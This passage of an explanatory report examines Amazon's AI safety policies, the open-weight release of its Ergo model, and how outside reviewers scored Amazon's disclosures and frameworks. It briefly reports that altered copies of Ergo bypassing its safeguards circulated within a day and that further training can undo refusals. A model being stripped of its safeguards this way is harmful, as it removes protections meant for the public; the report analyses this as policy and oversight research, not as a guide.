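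Amazon's research priorities seem to have broadened since then. In the OECD report, Amazon said it was supporting academic work on alignment, meaning methods for making models behave as their developers intend. It also said it had specialist firms and academics test its models for weapons risks. It gave no budget for this work, so readers can't compare it with the $20 million programme on fairness.

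### The release of Ergo

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work, for anyone to download. The security measures Amazon described in 2023 were partly meant to stop outsiders from obtaining a model's weights. That goal no longer applies to Ergo, and most of Amazon's controls on misuse don't work on a downloaded copy.

Someone who runs Ergo on their own machines sends nothing to Amazon, so Amazon can't filter their prompts, notice a pattern of suspicious requests or suspend their access. It also can't recall the model if a serious flaw is discovered. Screening the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests can still have an effect, because the results are part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further and undo the refusals.

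Altered versions of Ergo that bypass its safeguards were already circulating on 2 December, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Amazon's licence prohibits bypassing the safeguards, much as its 2023 policy prohibited getting around filters, but on Bedrock Amazon could enforce the rule by cutting a customer off. KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* reports that, under Amazon's guidance on the licence, anyone who deploys the weights is responsible for testing the model and adding suitable guardrails. Customers who use Ergo through Bedrock are still subject to automated abuse detection.

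The model's size makes misuse somewhat harder. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre processors, depending on the type, according to KIberblick. A home computer can't run it, but people can rent machines that can.

Amazon's main argument for releasing the weights is that customers want control over a model, either by running it on their own hardware or by adapting it with their own data. The dispute over Claude Fable shows why some would value this, since a company that runs Ergo itself doesn't have to let anyone else keep its prompts. Outside researchers can also study the model without asking Amazon for access.

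The release may also add little risk because comparable models were already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, outscored Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison. By the standard Amazon applied to Titan in 2023, a criminal who can already download Kimi might gain nothing from Ergo. But those benchmarks measure useful work, and two models with similar coding scores could differ a lot in the information they can give about pathogens or in how easily someone can remove their safeguards.

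Amazon's results table for Ergo's launch covers 12 benchmarks of coding, science, machine learning and professional work. None measures whether Ergo helps people make weapons or how often it refuses harmful requests. One, the machine-learning benchmark FrontierML, is relevant to automated AI research, the third risk in the Frontier Model Safety Framework. Ergo scored 24.5 on it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5, so Ergo is probably not close to replacing human AI researchers.

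Amazon may have published safety results elsewhere, such as in Ergo's model card, or may do so later. Its evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, by Krishna and colleagues, came out in January 2026, the month after the model's launch. Amazon presumably assessed Ergo before release, as its framework requires. Assessment before release matters more for Ergo than it did for Nova, because Amazon could still strengthen Nova's filters and monitoring after the radiological finding, but it can't do that for copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded.

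## How did outside reviewers rate Amazon's document against the others?

Reviewers who compared six companies' answers in 2023 ranked Amazon fifth, ahead of only Meta. One group counted how many of the government's recommended practices each company met, while two commentators judged the quality of the policies. Amazon's rank varies more in later comparisons because researchers scored different documents against different standards.

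### The Leverhulme Centre review

The most systematic comparison is the rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. The University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published it within days of the companies' answers. Fifteen reviewers, including AI forecasters, regulation experts and language model security specialists, compared each company's text with the 42 practices in the government practice paper. They gave 2 points if the company met a practice, 1 if it might have met it and 0 if it did not meet it, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked every score.

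| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F |

The points are calculated from the published percentages, and the grades come from the reviewers' bands, in which 50–60% is an E and 60–70% is a D.

The reviewers found Amazon's response short and less detailed than the others, but they thought its account of physical security at its data centres was particularly strong. They took points off under model reporting and information sharing. There, they wrote that Amazon did not mention risk management or model cards, which are public documents about a model's uses, limits and test results. They added that Amazon neither considered giving governments more information nor committed to outside audits.

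Every practice carried the same weight, so areas with more practices counted for more. Capability scaling had seven practices, a sixth of the total. It was the main reason Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points, since only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Amazon's scaling answer was probably the weakest part of its document, but the reviewers didn't single it out when they explained Amazon's mark.

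The reviewers found that all six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". This was generous to Amazon, whose five listed papers were about fairness and privacy. The reviewers suspected that the government had worded this practice too broadly. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data or the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by quickly withdrawing a model.

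### Checking the review against Amazon's text

Two of the reviewers' criticisms are accurate. Amazon didn't offer governments more information than it would give customers, and it didn't promise an outside audit of its models, though it mentioned independent assessments of its cloud security and said it used outside red teams.

The criticism about risk management fits Amazon's text less well. Amazon opened its answer on safety testing with the words "Risk management involves a careful assessment", and its answer on misuse described managing risks from the earliest stages of a model's development. The reviewers may have meant only that Amazon didn't discuss risk management under model reporting, where they took the points off.

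Amazon also devoted most of its answer on model reporting to AI Service Cards, which serve much the same purpose as model cards. A strict reviewer could still give it less than full credit, because a service card describes a service rather than the underlying model, and Amazon had not yet published one for Titan.

Amazon got an E, two points short of a D. If the reviewers had raised a single practice from 0 to 2, it would have had 51 points, or about 61%. One extra point would have left it on 59.5%. This narrow margin doesn't show that any of the marks was wrong.

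Amazon's rank is much more secure. It finished 13 points behind OpenAI and nine ahead of Meta, so the reviewers would have had to raise its scores on at least seven practices from 0 to 2 to move it up to fourth place. The order of the companies just above it is less reliable, since a single point separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The reviewers published their scoring spreadsheet so that readers could try different marks, and they invited criticism of the results.

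### The rankings by Soares and Gray

Nate Soares, who had criticised the government's request for leaving out independent risk assessment, also ranked the answers in MIRI's commentary. The commentary includes a second ranking by Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely. Both judged whether the policies were good, so a company could meet every item on the government's list and still fail. Soares would have given all six companies an F.

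Soares ranked Anthropic first, followed closely by OpenAI, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Gray used the same order but rated Anthropic and OpenAI about equal. Soares thought Amazon's policy was far worse than Microsoft's, while Gray thought it was only modestly worse.

Gray's criticism of Microsoft may explain the smaller gap. Gray objected that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes, whereas Google DeepMind explicitly mentioned an AI system helping someone assemble a bioweapon. Amazon left out the same dangers, so it did no better or worse than Microsoft on this point.

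Gray also distinguished security, such as stopping outsiders from stealing a model's weights, from safe deployment, which means not releasing a model that goes out of control or helps a customer do something catastrophic. The policies tend to mix the two. Gray thought Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be thinking most seriously about deployment, but doubted that either had security as impressive as Amazon's. Gray described Amazon as an experienced technology company that wants to sell products and takes security seriously, and noted that it had described many measures it had already taken in its detailed security answers.

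This praise is limited because Gray was judging Amazon as a whole and did not know what standards its AI teams followed. Amazon's own answer does not make this clear either.

In an earlier draft, Soares placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind, partly because Google DeepMind seemed to be steering the discussion towards short-term concerns about bias. Soares reversed the order after Gray argued that Google DeepMind's answers were equal or better in all nine areas. Neither reviewer moved Amazon out of fifth place.

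### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), later assessed what Amazon disclosed rather than how safe its policies were. Its researchers score developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how customers use the models.

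| Edition | Source of the information | Indicators | Amazon's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 12 | 37 |
| May 2024 | Companies submitted reports | Same 100 | 41 | 58 |
| December 2025 | Seven companies, including Amazon, submitted reports; researchers compiled six | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | 39 | 41 |

Amazon's 12 points in 2023 remain the lowest score in the index's history. Its score rose 29 points in May 2024, the third-largest rise among the eight companies scored in both editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The indicators had not changed, but companies could now give the researchers previously unpublished information, and on average they did so for about 17 indicators. Some of Amazon's rise may therefore reflect the new procedure.

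The summit document didn't help Amazon much in that edition. Amazon cited it for three indicators about training data and scored zero on each, which is unsurprising because the document names no dataset.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that by December 2025 Amazon was in the top half of the 13 companies, although its score was slightly below the average. IBM, on 95 points, and two other high scorers pulled the average up. Amazon ranked above OpenAI and Meta but below Anthropic.

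Amazon's model in this edition was Nova Premier. Stanford CRFM gave it one point for disclosing risk thresholds and another for disclosing measures against model theft, both because of the Frontier Model Safety Framework. The first point reflects a change since 2023 in what Amazon was willing to publish.

Amazon still disclosed little about training data, scoring on only three of the 20 indicators that cover it. For example, it mentioned a licensing agreement with the *New York Times* but received no point for naming its licensed sources, because it didn't make clear whether there were others. It also scored nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

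The index's researchers gave Amazon no point for its risk evaluations either. They required results for a majority of the risks a company lists, and Amazon had published figures on weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful content, but none on fairness, robustness or privacy.

### The 2025 study of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, the same as Microsoft and the median. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

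| Part of risk management | Amazon | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 16% | 17% |
| Reducing risks | 23% | 21% |
| Governance | 21% | 20% |

Amazon's scores were close to typical except in identifying risks, where it scored five points lower. This category covers how a company chooses which risks to track, looks for new ones and works out how each could lead to harm. Amazon was one of the few companies to suggest that red teaming might reveal new kinds of risk, but no company scored above 10% for having a process to find them.

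The researchers deliberately set a demanding standard, under which a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%. They also gave less credit for statements about what a company "may" do than for firm promises. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Amazon likewise gives no way to measure "material uplift".

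### Why the scores do not form a trend

Amazon scored 58% in the 2023 Leverhulme review and 18% in the later study of frameworks, but the drop mostly reflects a harder test. Anthropic, which came first in both, fell from 82% to 34%. Amazon's 2023 document, which contained no thresholds, would probably have scored below 18% on the later study's 65 criteria.

The researchers also examined different things. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared a set of answers with the government's list. The transparency researchers count disclosures about a company's flagship model, so a company can earn points by openly describing a poor practice. Many of the disclosures they count, such as energy use, have little to do with catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, so Amazon got no credit for the Nova Premier evaluation it had published separately.

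Even the transparency scores for 2024 and 2025 are not directly comparable. The researchers changed the indicators for the first time in the December 2025 edition and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The set of companies also changed. Amazon lost two points while the average fell by 17, but these figures don't establish that Amazon became less open, or that it improved while others declined.

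Comparing ranks instead of percentages avoids some of these problems, but the two rankings differ. Among the six companies in the Leverhulme review, Amazon ranked fifth in 2023 and joint last in the study of frameworks. Meta ranked last in 2023 but third of the six in the study of frameworks. Stelling and colleagues attributed Meta's higher rank to its framework's unusually detailed commitments on how threats could develop and on monitoring after release. They said other assessments rank Meta lower because those assessments consider more than the framework.

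### What a company's own account can prove

All these scores depend heavily on what companies wrote about themselves. Gray warned that such texts offer little to evaluate unless a company rejects the premise of a question or gives a plainly bad answer. One company might offer up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, but it is unclear whether the difference matters, or whether a company that gives no figure pays more or less. Gray thought a meaningful judgement would require looking at companies' track records and other statements, and Soares wrote that their actual behaviour is what matters.

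Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underrate a company that takes precautions without describing them, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A company can also keep a promise that is too weak to matter, for example by setting a threshold so high that a dangerous model would stay below it.

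Amazon may well have done more in 2023 than it wrote down. But it didn't say when it would stop deploying a model, even though the government had asked about this directly. A company with such a rule had good reason to state it, so the omission is some evidence that Amazon had none.

Anyone can see that AWS published the service card promised for Titan, but promises about security inside the company are much harder to verify. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the White House commitments, with results from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The researchers criticised the commitments' vague wording and found that nobody had set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them.

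Evidence was scarcest on the protection of model weights. According to Wan and colleagues, 11 of 16 companies that had made the commitments had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were carrying out this one. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed such measures, partly because the index had led some of them to publish more. Specific questions can thus elicit information that a general promise does not, although describing security measures does not prove that they work.

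Outside testing could supply some of that proof, depending on how independent the testers are. In its 2025 transparency report, Amazon named the firms that had evaluated Nova Premier before release and said it paid them. Stanford CRFM still withheld the point for this indicator because Amazon had not disclosed the terms of the work, such as who decides whether to publish the results.
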